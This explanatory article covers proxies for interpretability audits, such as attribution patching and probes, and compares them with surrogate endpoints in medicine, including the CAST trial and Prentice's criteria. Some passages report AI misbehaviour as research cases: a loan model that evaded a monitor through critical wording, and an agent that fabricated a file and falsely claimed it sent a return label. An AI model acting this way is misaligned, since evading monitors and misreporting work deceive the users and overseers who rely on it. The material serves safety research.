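# Cheap learned proxies for expensive interpretability audits and when they can be trusted

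## Expensive audits and their cheap substitutes

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. In its most trusted experiments, which are causal, a researcher changes something inside a running model and records what happens to the output. Each such measurement is an *exact audit*. A single audit is quick, but a complete survey of a large model can require billions, so researchers and AI companies use *proxies*, which are quantities that take less work to obtain. A proxy stands in for the exact audit or for some other demanding judgement, such as an expert's opinion that a conversation is dangerous. Whether a proxy is good enough depends partly on its accuracy and partly on how people use it. An estimate that works well for deciding which parts of a model to study next can be useless for deciding whether to block a user's request.

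### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. To produce these scores, it computes many intermediate numbers, called *activations*, in a stack of *layers*. Each layer takes the output of the earlier layers and adds to it.

Inside a layer, *attention heads* move information between positions in the text. They let the model use "Paris" when it reaches the end of "Paris is the capital of". *Multilayer perceptron (MLP) neurons* work at one position at a time. Each takes a weighted sum of the activations there and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. A single layer can have more than ten thousand of these neurons.

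*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) defines a component as anything in the network that takes in a signal, processes it and outputs an activation, so a component can be a single neuron or a whole layer. A researcher can test components of any size, but testing smaller ones gives a more precise answer and takes more computation.

### Activation patching

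For most of the cases that follow, the exact audit is *activation patching*. The researcher replaces one component's activation with its value from a contrasting input and measures the change in output. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, illustrate it with the prompts "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". Following the general recipe that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give, the experiment goes like this:

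1. Run the model on the Rome prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Paris prompt and record a score, for instance the logit for "France" minus the logit for "Italy".
3. Run the Paris prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the Rome run. Everything after that component recomputes from the altered value.
4. Subtract the score in step 2 from the new score.
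5. Go back to step 3 with the next component.

In symbols, let $M$ be the score, $x$ the Paris prompt, and $a_i'$ the activation of component $i$ on the Rome prompt. The effect of component $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = M(x;\ a_i \leftarrow a_i') - M(x).$$

Suppose France's logit is 6 higher than Italy's in the unpatched run but only 1 higher in the patched run. The effect is −5, and the component evidently carries much of the information the model uses to tell the two cities apart. An effect near zero means the swap made little or no difference.

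The choice of prompts matters because patching only tests what differs between them. The Paris and Rome prompts otherwise use the same sentence, so the experiment doesn't test the parts of the model that handle English grammar. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates the parts that represent the language.

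Cirillo and colleagues applied the method beyond text, to a network that classifies sounds from their spectrograms. They took the first MLP block's output from a run on a recording of a vacuum cleaner and inserted it into a run on a recording of rain. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's prediction changed. Patching the second or third block instead also changed the prediction.

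$\Delta_i$ is "exact" in the sense that it is the true result of that particular replacement, not an approximation. However, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and Mueller, 2026) shows that it also includes interactions with other components.

The trouble is step 5. Every patch needs its own forward pass, meaning a full run of the model from input to output. And one pair of cities shows little about how a model recalls capitals in general, so the researcher has to repeat the sweep over many prompts and average. With 10,000 components and 1,000 prompts, that comes to

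$$10{,}000 \times 1{,}000 = 10{,}000{,}000$$

forward passes. (Saving the activations and recording the unpatched scores adds two passes per prompt, or 2,000, which hardly registers.) At the level of neurons the count gets much worse, because the same neuron at two positions in the text counts as two things to patch. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron positions for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model from 2022. At a thousand passes a second, that single prompt would take a month.

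### Three families of proxy

*Gradient estimates* are the oldest way around this and take the least compute. A gradient is the rate at which the output score changes for a small change in an activation, and one backward pass computes it for every activation. *Attribution patching* multiplies that rate by the difference between the activations on the two prompts. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, regardless of the number of components, so the ten million passes in the example fall to 3,000. The result is an approximation because it assumes the score changes linearly with each activation, while the network is nonlinear.

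*Models trained to predict audit results* learn from past patching experiments. Li and colleagues fine-tuned language models on recorded patching outcomes, so that the models could answer in words whether a patch they had not seen would change the output, and what the output would become. They regard these answers as fast but provisional, and want stricter methods to confirm them when the stakes are high. A narrower version keeps the gradient estimate and learns only its error. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) do this in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They patch a small sample of components, record the exact effect minus the estimate for each (the *proxy error*), and use those errors to adjust the estimates for the components they did not patch.

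*Probes* are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input and predict a label, such as "this request is for help with a cyberattack". In the simplest kind, a linear probe, the score is a weighted sum of the activations, $w \cdot a + b$, rescaled to a number between 0 and 1. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes are attractive because the model already computes its activations to respond, so the only added computation is running the probe. With a threshold $\tau$ and an action to take whenever the score exceeds it, the probe becomes a *gate*, a rule for letting a response through, blocking it or sending it for further checking.

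Trained predictors and probes save compute by *amortising*. A team runs the full method once on a set of cases, fits a predictor to the results, and reuses the predictor on new cases. Plain attribution patching doesn't amortise, since each new prompt needs a fresh gradient. In the running example, a team could patch all 10,000 components on 100 of the 1,000 prompts, which takes one million passes, and predict the effects on the other 900. If the predictions are good enough, this cuts the compute by nine tenths, but it saves nothing if the team only needed 100 prompts. If fitting takes $F$ units of compute, an exact answer takes $c$ and a prediction takes $p$, the predictor breaks even after $F/(c-p)$ new cases. Zhang, Zheng and Wang project that the version of their correction that learns from earlier prompts would break even after 500 to 2,700 prompts on the tasks where it helps at all.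 They find that in shorter analyses the compute is better used on additional exact measurements.

The audit results used as training labels don't have to be exact. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) proves that a predictor can learn the right function from very noisy labels as long as they are correct on average. Random noise only slows training down, but the predictor also learns any consistent bias in the labels, and more data will not remove it. Gradient estimates therefore can't replace patching as the source of labels, because their errors on a given prompt often lean in the same direction (Zhang, Zheng and Wang).

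### What the proxy is supposed to predict

Discussions of these methods tend to conflate three targets: the causal effect of a component, an internal state of the model, and harm in the world.

Activation patching measures a component's causal effect. Anyone with access to the model can check this effect, but a large effect does not mean that the component is doing something harmful. For example, an attention head that carries the word "Paris" to the end of the sentence has a large effect on a harmless answer.

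An internal state, such as an intent to deceive, is much harder to establish. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, examine strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. Labelling an example as strategic deception requires a claim about what the model believes and wants. An opossum plays dead by reflex, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude. Smith and colleagues discuss a language model that other researchers had trained to assess loan applications, with rewards that favoured certain nationalities and a monitor that penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to summarise disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned this, or it may only have picked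 up a habit of wording that training rewarded. Patching could provide useful evidence by showing which components drive the critical language, but that alone would not establish intent. Smith and colleagues conclude that the field lacks examples of strategic deception that can be labelled with confidence, which are needed to measure how well a detector works.

Real-world harm happens outside the model. For example, whether a response helps somebody break into a computer network depends on who reads it and what they do next. A company cannot observe this when it decides whether to block the response, so it judges the text.

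Developers train most deployed probes on labels produced by people or other models, not on the results of causal audits. For Google's Gemini probes, cybersecurity experts curated and labelled short attack prompts and harmless questions that resemble them, and synthetic conversations supplied further examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic train their classifiers on synthetic data and give each whole exchange between user and model a single label for whether it contains harmful content that calls for a refusal. The resulting error rates measure agreement with the labels, but not whether the probe reads anything that the model itself uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists probes' tendency to pick up correlations rather than causal variables among the field's unsolved problems.

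The label a probe learns can be quite different from what the probe's name suggests. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark that shows this, gave AI agents everyday office and shopping tasks under pressure and looked for misleading reports. One agent had to forward a return label for a cabinet but found the attachment unreadable. It wrote its own text file under the original filename and told the user it had sent the printable label. A language model judges such reports against the record of what the agent did, explicitly leaving intent aside. The probes learn to predict these verdicts from the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processes the transcript afterwards. Such a probe may well be useful for catching false reports, but it cannot read the acting agent's internal state because it never receives that agent's activations.

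### Measuring the errors

For a proxy that outputs a number, such as an estimated effect $\hat\Delta_i$, the usual summary is R-squared:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\Delta_i - \hat\Delta_i)^2}{\sum_i (\Delta_i - \bar\Delta)^2},$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average exact effect. A value of 1 means that every estimate is right, and 0 means that the estimates do no better than guessing the average every time. Negative values are possible and mean that they do worse. Because the errors enter as squares, a few components with large effects can dominate the result, and a high R-squared is compatible with poor estimates for most of the small ones.

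Suppose a proxy gives each case a score and flags those above a threshold as harmful. Its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its *false negative rate* is the share of harmful cases it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate. Researchers often report the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) because it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

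AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no operator would choose. The AgentDecept probe for outright false statements has an AUROC of 0.979, but when Zhang, Yan and colleagues set its threshold to raise a false alarm on 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 7 of the 37 deceptive runs (18.9%). It caught 21 at a 2% false alarm rate and all 37 at 5%. These figures make the probe look somewhat better than it is, because false alarms are counted per turn and the benchmark's runs average 16 turns. If turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would put at least one false alarm in about 15% of honest runs, and a 5% rate in more than half. Turns in the same run resemble each other, so the real per-run rates are probably lower, but they will still be well above 1% and 5%.

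### Ranking components and blocking responses

Interpretability researchers can tolerate errors of this size because they mostly use a proxy to choose which components to test. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, describe the normal practice as making fast estimates for the whole model and then intervening directly on a short list. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues propose a version in which the researcher sorts components by the size of their attribution-patching estimate and then patches them exactly, starting from the top. For one prompt with 10,000 components and a short list of 100, that takes about 100 passes instead of 10,000. If the gradient overestimated a component's effect, the researcher finds out on patching it and can drop it. The short list depends only on how the proxy ranks components, so a proxy that doubled every effect would produce the same list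 despite a very poor R-squared.

A gate has much less room for error. It compares each score with a fixed threshold, so the level of the score matters as well as the order. If a change in traffic raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same but the false positive rate climbs. Each error also harms someone, either a user with a legitimate question or the victim of an attack that got through. Real attacks are also rare. Suppose 100 exchanges in a million are harmful, and a gate has a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10%. It stops 90 harmful exchanges and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of its refusals are justified. This is why the Gemini team, when choosing a threshold, gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks, and why Cunningham and colleagues emphasized a system that flags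 only 0.05% of production traffic, or about 500 exchanges in a million. Unlike a ranking of attention heads, a gate also faces opponents, because people who want a forbidden answer will reword the request until one version passes.

A company can recover some of the researcher's slack with a *cascade*, in which a classifier that takes little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that takes more. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the first stage can then produce many more false positives, because it escalates exchanges that a single-stage gate would refuse. It can't be allowed more false negatives, because an exchange that the first stage lets through never reaches the second, just as a component with a wrongly tiny gradient estimate never reaches the short list. In the research setting, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues patch random subsets of the components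 they would otherwise have ignored, which lets them put a statistical bound on the size of what they missed. The equivalent for a gate is a *random audit*, which applies a resource-intensive check to cases drawn at random, including ones the gate would have let through.

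## How medicine tests a substitute endpoint

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Drug trials that wait for patients to recover or die can take years, so for decades researchers have often measured a *surrogate endpoint* instead, something that changes sooner and that they expect to predict the outcome patients care about. For example, they measure blood pressure in place of strokes, and tumour shrinkage in place of survival. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) describes drugs for irregular heartbeats as the most famous case in which this approach went wrong.

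Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and these people are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, and doctors hoped that they would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. Before the main phase, patients took one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) while a portable monitor recorded their heartbeats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators randomised only the patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed (1,727 of the first 2,309). This design favoured the substitute endpoint, suppression of the extra beats, because everyone who took a drug in the main phase had already shown that response.

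After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). Total mortality was about 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped this part of the trial early. The final results were similar, with 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, according to the medical digest Journal Watch. Two-thirds of these deaths were from arrhythmia, the kind of death the drugs were meant to prevent.

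Nobody disputes this result, but Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, argue that doctors have applied it far beyond the patients studied. For more than three decades, they have largely avoided flecainide in people with almost any structural abnormality of the heart. Nearly four-fifths of CAST's patients had joined within 30 days of a heart attack, and more than a third had received no treatment to restore blood flow. Flecainide slows electrical signals in the heart, which can set off new arrhythmias in tissue that is short of blood. Patients with stable disease may face much less risk, but the evidence is mixed. In one cohort of 3,445 people on flecainide or related drugs, those without obstructed arteries or a history of dangerous arrhythmia had no excess mortality, but those with obstructed arteries did considerably worse than similar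 patients on another drug. All of this evidence is observational or preliminary, and Karakasis and colleagues don't think it should change practice yet. Their caution about generalizing from CAST is still justified, because a surrogate's failure is as specific to the patients and drugs in the trial as its success would have been. CAST's preliminary report also left open whether the result applied to anyone else.

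### The surrogate paradox

An invented example shows how a drug can suppress extra beats and raise mortality even if the beats really are dangerous. Suppose that half of untreated patients have extra beats, and that 10% of patients with them die within a year, compared with 5% of patients without them. Expected mortality is

$$0.5 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times 5\% = 7.5\%.$$

A drug then cuts the share of patients with extra beats from 50% to 20%. If it did nothing else, mortality would fall to

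$$0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 5\% = 6\%.$$

But suppose the drug also disturbs the heart in a second way, which adds 4 percentage points to everyone's risk. Mortality is now 10%, a third higher than with no treatment.

This is the *surrogate paradox*. The drug improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate value goes with a lower risk of death, yet more patients die. Checking within the trial whether the surrogate still predicts death would not reveal the problem. Among treated patients, 14% of those with extra beats die, compared with 9% of those without. The gap is five points, as in the untreated group, so extra beats still predict death as well as they did before.

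### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test a few months before CAST's results appeared. Under the definition in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989), a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome.

He then turned this definition into conditions that researchers can check against data. His version deals with events over time, but Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, give a simpler one for outcomes that either happen or don't. Let $Z$ be the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the true outcome, with $T=1$ for a death. The main condition is

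$$P(T=1 \mid S, Z) = P(T=1 \mid S).$$

Patients with the same surrogate value must have the same risk of death whichever treatment they received. The surrogate must also predict death, so that $P(T=1 \mid S) \neq P(T=1)$.

The reasoning takes one line of probability. Mortality under a treatment is the risk at each surrogate value, weighted by how many patients have that value:

$$P(T=1 \mid Z) = \sum_s P(T=1 \mid S=s, Z)\, P(S=s \mid Z).$$

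If the main condition holds, $Z$ drops out of the first factor, so a treatment that doesn't change the surrogate doesn't change mortality. For a change in the surrogate to imply a change in mortality, the surrogate must also predict death, and the changes in different patients must not cancel out exactly. Prentice assumes they don't. The invented drug fails the main condition because patients with extra beats have a 14% risk on the drug and a 10% risk without it.

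Because the condition includes the treatment $Z$, validating a surrogate for one treatment does not validate it for all others. Prentice notes that blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking history could be a surrogate in a trial of anti-smoking education but would be useless in a trial of a pill to prevent lung cancer.

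He also shows how demanding the condition is. Some of his colleagues were studying whether diagnoses of advanced breast cancer could replace deaths as the endpoint in evaluating mammography. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis had almost no risk of dying from breast cancer. It would also have to be narrow enough that, once a woman had the diagnosis, earlier screening made no difference to her survival. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

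Testing the condition is harder still, because researchers have to establish that a difference is absent. They may find no significant effect of treatment at a given surrogate value only because the trial has too few patients. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) add that the conditions are equivalent to Prentice's definition only when the endpoints are binary. Wolfson and Henn (2014) describe a causal problem in *Hard, harder, hardest*. Randomisation makes the two arms comparable at the start, but the surrogate is measured later and the treatment affects it. Comparing patients across arms who have the same surrogate value is therefore no longer a randomised comparison. For example, patients who still have extra beats on a drug may be sicker than patients who have them on placebo.

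### Proportion of treatment effect explained

Passing a significance test is weak evidence for a surrogate, so Freedman and colleagues suggested estimating how much of the treatment's effect runs through it. Researchers estimate the effect twice, once without the surrogate in the regression ($\beta$) and once with it ($\beta_{\text{adj}}$). The proportion explained is

$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_{\text{adj}}}{\beta}.$$

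If the treatment works entirely through the surrogate, nothing is left after the adjustment and the proportion is 1.

Freedman and colleagues use the example of a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men. Heart attacks and coronary deaths were less common on the drug (6.9%) than on placebo (8.8%). The effect on the log-odds scale was −0.261, and it shrank to −0.131 after adjustment for cholesterol levels one year into the trial, so cholesterol explained about half of the benefit. However, the 95% confidence interval for this proportion ran from 0.07 to 5.91, which they admit is too wide to be useful.

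Dividing by $\beta$ is a problem because $\beta$ was only about twice its standard error (the typical size of its random error). Under the assumptions Freedman and colleagues tabulate, a trial with an effect that size would have at most a 39% chance of showing that a perfect surrogate explains at least half of the effect. The chance rises to 92% when the effect is four standard errors, but few trials produce such clear effects.

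The proportion explained is also not really a proportion, because it can be negative. The invented drug raises mortality by 2.5 points overall and by 4 points at any fixed surrogate value, so the proportion explained is $1 - 4/2.5 = -0.6$. A negative value is at least a warning, but no single percentage can describe a drug that has two opposite effects on mortality.

### Principal stratification

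In 2002, Frangakis and Rubin proposed an approach that avoids the non-randomised comparison that undermines Prentice's test. Each patient has two potential surrogate values, $S(1)$ with the treatment and $S(0)$ without it. Patients with the same pair of values form a *principal stratum*. The pair includes both possible outcomes for the surrogate, so it doesn't depend on whether the patient was actually treated. A comparison of treated and untreated patients within a stratum is therefore still randomised.

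The central requirement is *causal necessity*. If the treatment wouldn't change a patient's surrogate, it shouldn't change the patient's outcome either. Averaged over such patients,

$$P(T(1)=1 \mid S(1)=S(0)) = P(T(0)=1 \mid S(1)=S(0)),$$

where $T(1)$ and $T(0)$ are the outcomes with and without treatment. Wolfson and Henn pair this with *causal sufficiency*, which says that a large enough change in the surrogate does bring a change in the outcome.

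If the invented drug never gives anyone extra beats, then 20% of patients have them with or without the drug, 30% have them only without it, and 50% never have them. For the 30%, the drug lowers the risk of death from 10% to 9%, because suppressing the beats lowers it by five percentage points and the second effect raises it by four. For everyone else, the risk rises by four points. The average change is $0.3 \times (-1) + 0.7 \times 4 = 2.5$ points, as before. This is the most informative description of the drug so far, and a doctor could even use it to decide whom to treat.

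Nobody can observe the strata. A treated patient without extra beats might belong to the 30% or to the 50%, and researchers can't find out what would have happened to that patient on placebo. Enrolling more patients doesn't help, since each receives only one treatment. Researchers have to rely on assumptions, like the one above that the drug never causes extra beats. In some trials they can assume that every placebo patient has the same surrogate value, as when the surrogate is a substance that the body makes only with the treatment. But even then they can't tell which placebo patients would have responded to the drug.

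### Comparing many trials

The dominant approach in cancer research is now to judge a surrogate less by mechanism than by its track record in past trials that measured both the surrogate and the true outcome. Researchers examine two kinds of association in those trials. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, trace both to work from 2000.

*Individual-level association* describes how well the surrogate predicts the outcome across patients, after adjusting for treatment. *Trial-level association* describes how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome, across trials. If $\alpha_i$ is the effect on the surrogate in trial $i$ and $\beta_i$ the effect on the true outcome, then

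$$R^2_{\text{trial}} = \frac{\text{Cov}(\alpha, \beta)^2}{\text{Var}(\alpha)\,\text{Var}(\beta)}.$$

A value of 1 means the trials fall exactly on a line, so the effect on the surrogate determines the effect on the outcome.

Individual-level and trial-level associations can differ a great deal. In *Surrogate endpoints in mature B-cell neoplasms*, Simon, Al-Sawaf and colleagues (2024) report both for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, where patients now live so long that trials rarely run until they die. The surrogate is progression-free survival, the time until the cancer advances or the patient dies. Its correlation with overall survival was 0.97 at the individual level, or 0.94 when squared, but R-squared at the trial level was only 0.56. Simon and colleagues think better treatments after a relapse partly explain why longer progression-free survival doesn't always mean longer life. A patient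 whose cancer returns early has a worse outlook than one whose cancer stays away, but a drug that delays the return may add little to survival if the next drug works well.

The best result comes from kidney disease, which doctors track by the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) summarises an analysis of 66 randomised trials. For the change in filtration rate over three years, trial-level R-squared was 0.97. The predicted outcome included severe loss of filtration as well as dialysis and transplants, so part of the agreement may arise because filtration appears in both measures. A stricter outcome gave 0.92, with much more uncertainty. R-squared also depended on the period measured, falling to 0.55 when researchers left out the immediate change that many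 drugs cause at the start of treatment.

A high R-squared does not rule out harm. Suppose a whole class of heart drugs has the same 4-point side effect as the invented drug, and the drugs differ only in how well they suppress extra beats. If a drug cuts the share of patients with extra beats by $r$ percentage points, mortality changes by

$$4 - 0.05\,r$$

points. The trials fall on a perfect line and R-squared is 1. Yet even a drug that eliminates extra beats entirely, with $r = 50$, raises mortality by 1.5 points. What gives the harm away is the intercept, the expected effect on the outcome of a drug that doesn't affect the surrogate at all. In the kidney analysis it was close to zero, which is as important as the 0.97.

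The method's main weakness is that it needs many trials, since each trial counts as a single data point. Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics*, simulated collections of 10 to 30 trials with a yes-or-no surrogate. When the true trial-level R-squared was 0.95, the main estimates were about 0.25 too low on average, and when it was 0.30, they were about 0.1 too high. A mediocre estimate could therefore come from an excellent surrogate or a poor one.

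One trial, however large, is not enough to validate a surrogate endpoint. In *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) train models that combine several early measurements into one surrogate. They point out that, under mild assumptions, a researcher can rescale any single measurement that the treatment affects so that it reproduces the average effect in a given trial. They also warn against the obvious way to train such a model, predicting the outcome from the early measurements. If poor general health both worsens the measurements and shortens lives, the model will use this association to predict deaths well, but it may still be wrong about what a treatment does.

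### How large an effect is enough

Even with a good trial-level association, a small improvement in the surrogate may not mean any improvement in the outcome. The *surrogate threshold effect* is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which researchers can predict a significant benefit in the outcome. To find it, they fit a line through past trials, $\hat\beta = a + b\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the effect on the surrogate and $\hat\beta$ is the predicted effect on the outcome. They then calculate a 95% prediction interval for the effect on the outcome in a new trial. The threshold is the value of $\alpha$ at which the whole interval first lies on the side of benefit.

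In follicular lymphoma, a slow-growing blood cancer, one candidate surrogate is the share of patients in complete remission after 30 months. Simon and colleagues cite an analysis in which a rise in that share from 50% to 61% was enough to predict a benefit for progression-free survival. Progression-free survival is itself a surrogate, and no one has yet examined whether the 30-month remission rate predicts overall survival.

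The threshold is more practical than R-squared because it accounts for the intercept and the uncertainty as well as the fit. For the invented class of drugs, mortality would fall only if a drug cut the share of patients with extra beats by more than 80 percentage points. Only 50% of patients have them to begin with, so no drug could reach the threshold. But the threshold is calculated from past trials, so it applies to a new drug only if that drug follows the same fitted line.

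Hsiao and Parast try to loosen that assumption. They use completed trials to learn how the relationship between surrogate and outcome varies from trial to trial, then simulate many versions of it for a new trial that has measured only the surrogate. The share of simulations in which the treatment does harm estimates the probability of the surrogate paradox. This probability is the right quantity to estimate for a new trial, because a completed trial already shows whether the paradox occurred. The estimate still assumes that the relationship in the new trial varies as it did in the old ones, and a drug with an entirely new side effect would violate that assumption.

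### From evidence to approval

Health technology assessment agencies advise health systems on whether to pay for a treatment. Taylor and colleagues describe how these agencies sort the evidence for a surrogate into three levels, with level 1 the strongest.

| Level | What researchers need to show | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The surrogate plausibly lies on the path from disease to outcome | Biology and clinical knowledge |
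| 2 | The surrogate predicts the outcome in individual patients | Observational studies or trials |
| 1 | Treatment effects on the surrogate predict treatment effects on the outcome | Randomised trials, usually several |

Before CAST, only level 3 and level 2 evidence supported extra heartbeats as a surrogate. Level 1 evidence should also come from the same disease and class of treatment. Taylor and colleagues give the example of LDL cholesterol, which is a valid surrogate for cardiovascular deaths in statin trials but seems to predict them less well for fibrates, another group of drugs that act on blood fats.

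Agencies haven't agreed on how strong a level 1 association must be. Germany's agency asks for a correlation of at least 0.85, which corresponds to an R-squared of about 0.72. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of cancer trials in which only 23% of surrogates reached that correlation with overall survival, while 52% had a correlation of 0.7 or below.

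Drug regulators don't always require a surrogate to be fully validated. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes *validated* surrogates, which can support ordinary approval, from surrogates that are *reasonably likely* to predict benefit. The latter can support only accelerated approval, a faster route for serious conditions, with later trials to check the benefit. This has sometimes worked well, as with imatinib, a leukaemia drug mentioned by Hsiao and Parast, which the FDA first approved on the basis of blood measurements and which later turned out to extend survival. Gonzalez, Swersky and Salem (2026) report in *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* that in other cases later trials failed to confirm a survival benefit or contradicted it. Taylor and colleagues report that more than half of drug approvals in the US and Europe now rest on surrogates.

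The FDA has published no statistical threshold for either category, so researchers choose their own. Ge and colleagues describe the rules one team used in 2024 to ask the FDA's advisers to accept a surrogate for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. To count as validated, the surrogate needed a trial-level R-squared above 0.8 on at least one of two estimates, among other conditions. To count as reasonably likely, it could fall short at the trial level as long as the individual-level odds ratio was significant and greater than 3. This second route is weaker than it looks, because in simulations by Ge and colleagues the estimates averaged about 5.6 when the true odds ratio was 1, which means no association.

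Two checklists are meant to make such choices visible. CONSORT-Surrogate covers reports of finished trials, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* covers trial protocols. Under CONSORT-Surrogate, researchers must say that their main outcome is a surrogate and name the outcome it replaces. They must also give the evidence for the surrogate, including whether it comes from the same kind of treatment, disease and population, and discuss whether the trial was large and long enough to detect harms. Another item asks them to report whether participants were told that the trial would measure a surrogate. Manyara and colleagues could not find a published trial report that did this properly, so they adapted an example from a protocol.

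### Four questions for a proxy

These tests carry over to neural networks with a change of units. A prompt or a component takes the place of the patient, and a change to the model, such as further training, takes the place of the drug. Someone who wants to rely on a proxy then has four questions to answer:

1. *Is there a plausible mechanism?* There should be a reason for the proxy to move with the target. A gradient, for example, measures how the output score responds to small changes in the same activation that patching replaces.
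2. *Is there an individual-level association?* Across single prompts or components, the proxy should predict the exact audit or whatever other judgement it replaces.
3. *Is there a trial-level association?* Across many changes to a model, the effect on the proxy should predict the effect on the target, which is the evidence a company would need to approve a release on the proxy's score.
4. *Does the evidence come from the same class of intervention?* A probe may track deception well in models that nobody trained against it. That is weak evidence about a model whose developers trained it to lower the probe's score.

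How many of these questions matter depends on how the proxy is used. A researcher who ranks the components of a fixed model by their estimated effects has no treatment to evaluate, and can manage with a mechanism and an individual-level association on the kind of prompts being studied. The other two questions matter once someone changes the model and uses the proxy to judge whether the change helped.

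## Attribution patching, an estimate from one gradient

Attribution patching uses standard calculus. The correlation between its estimates for individual components and the results of exact patching ranges from nearly perfect to none, depending on the model, the task and the size of the components.

### Deriving the estimate

Let $a$ be one component's activation on the original prompt, $a'$ its activation on the contrasting prompt, and $d = a' - a$ the difference. Write $M(a)$ for the output score as a function of this one activation, with everything else about the input held fixed. Activation patching measures

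$$\Delta = M(a + d) - M(a).$$

A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the function $M$ with the straight line that touches it at $a$:

$$M(a + d) \approx M(a) + \nabla M(a) \cdot d.$$

Subtracting $M(a)$ from both sides gives the attribution-patching estimate,

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a) \cdot d.$$

An activation is usually a list of numbers, and the gradient has one entry for each. If an attention head outputs only two numbers, a gradient of $(0.5, -2)$ and a difference of $(1, 0.3)$ give an estimated effect of $0.5 \times 1 - 2 \times 0.3 = -0.1$.

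One backward pass computes the gradients for all components, because the chain rule works back from the score through every later layer to reach the earliest activations. Each component's estimate then takes only a multiplication and a sum.

The estimate is exact if the score changes along a straight line between $a$ and $a + d$. How close the change is to a straight line depends partly on the score. One popular score, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the unpatched model's. It is zero before any patching and can't be negative, so the starting point is a minimum and every gradient there is zero. Attribution patching would therefore give every component an effect of zero, so it doesn't work with this score, as Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*.

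### A saturated activation

The logistic function shows how far off the estimate can be. Suppose that

$$M(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}},$$

which climbs from 0 to 1 in an S-shape and is almost flat at both ends. Its slope is $M(a)(1 - M(a))$. Patching moves the activation from 5 to −5, so $d = -10$.

At 5 the function is 0.9933 and its slope is 0.0066, so the estimated effect of moving to −5 is $0.0066 \times (-10)$, or about −0.07. At −5 the function is 0.0067, so the true effect is about −0.99. The estimate is too small by a factor of 15 because it uses only the slope at 5, and the function drops much more steeply between 5 and −5.

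Attribution patching can also overestimate an effect. If the activation starts at 0, where the slope is 0.25, and moves to −5, the estimate is −1.25. The true effect is −0.49, and no patch from that starting point could lower the score by more than 0.5.

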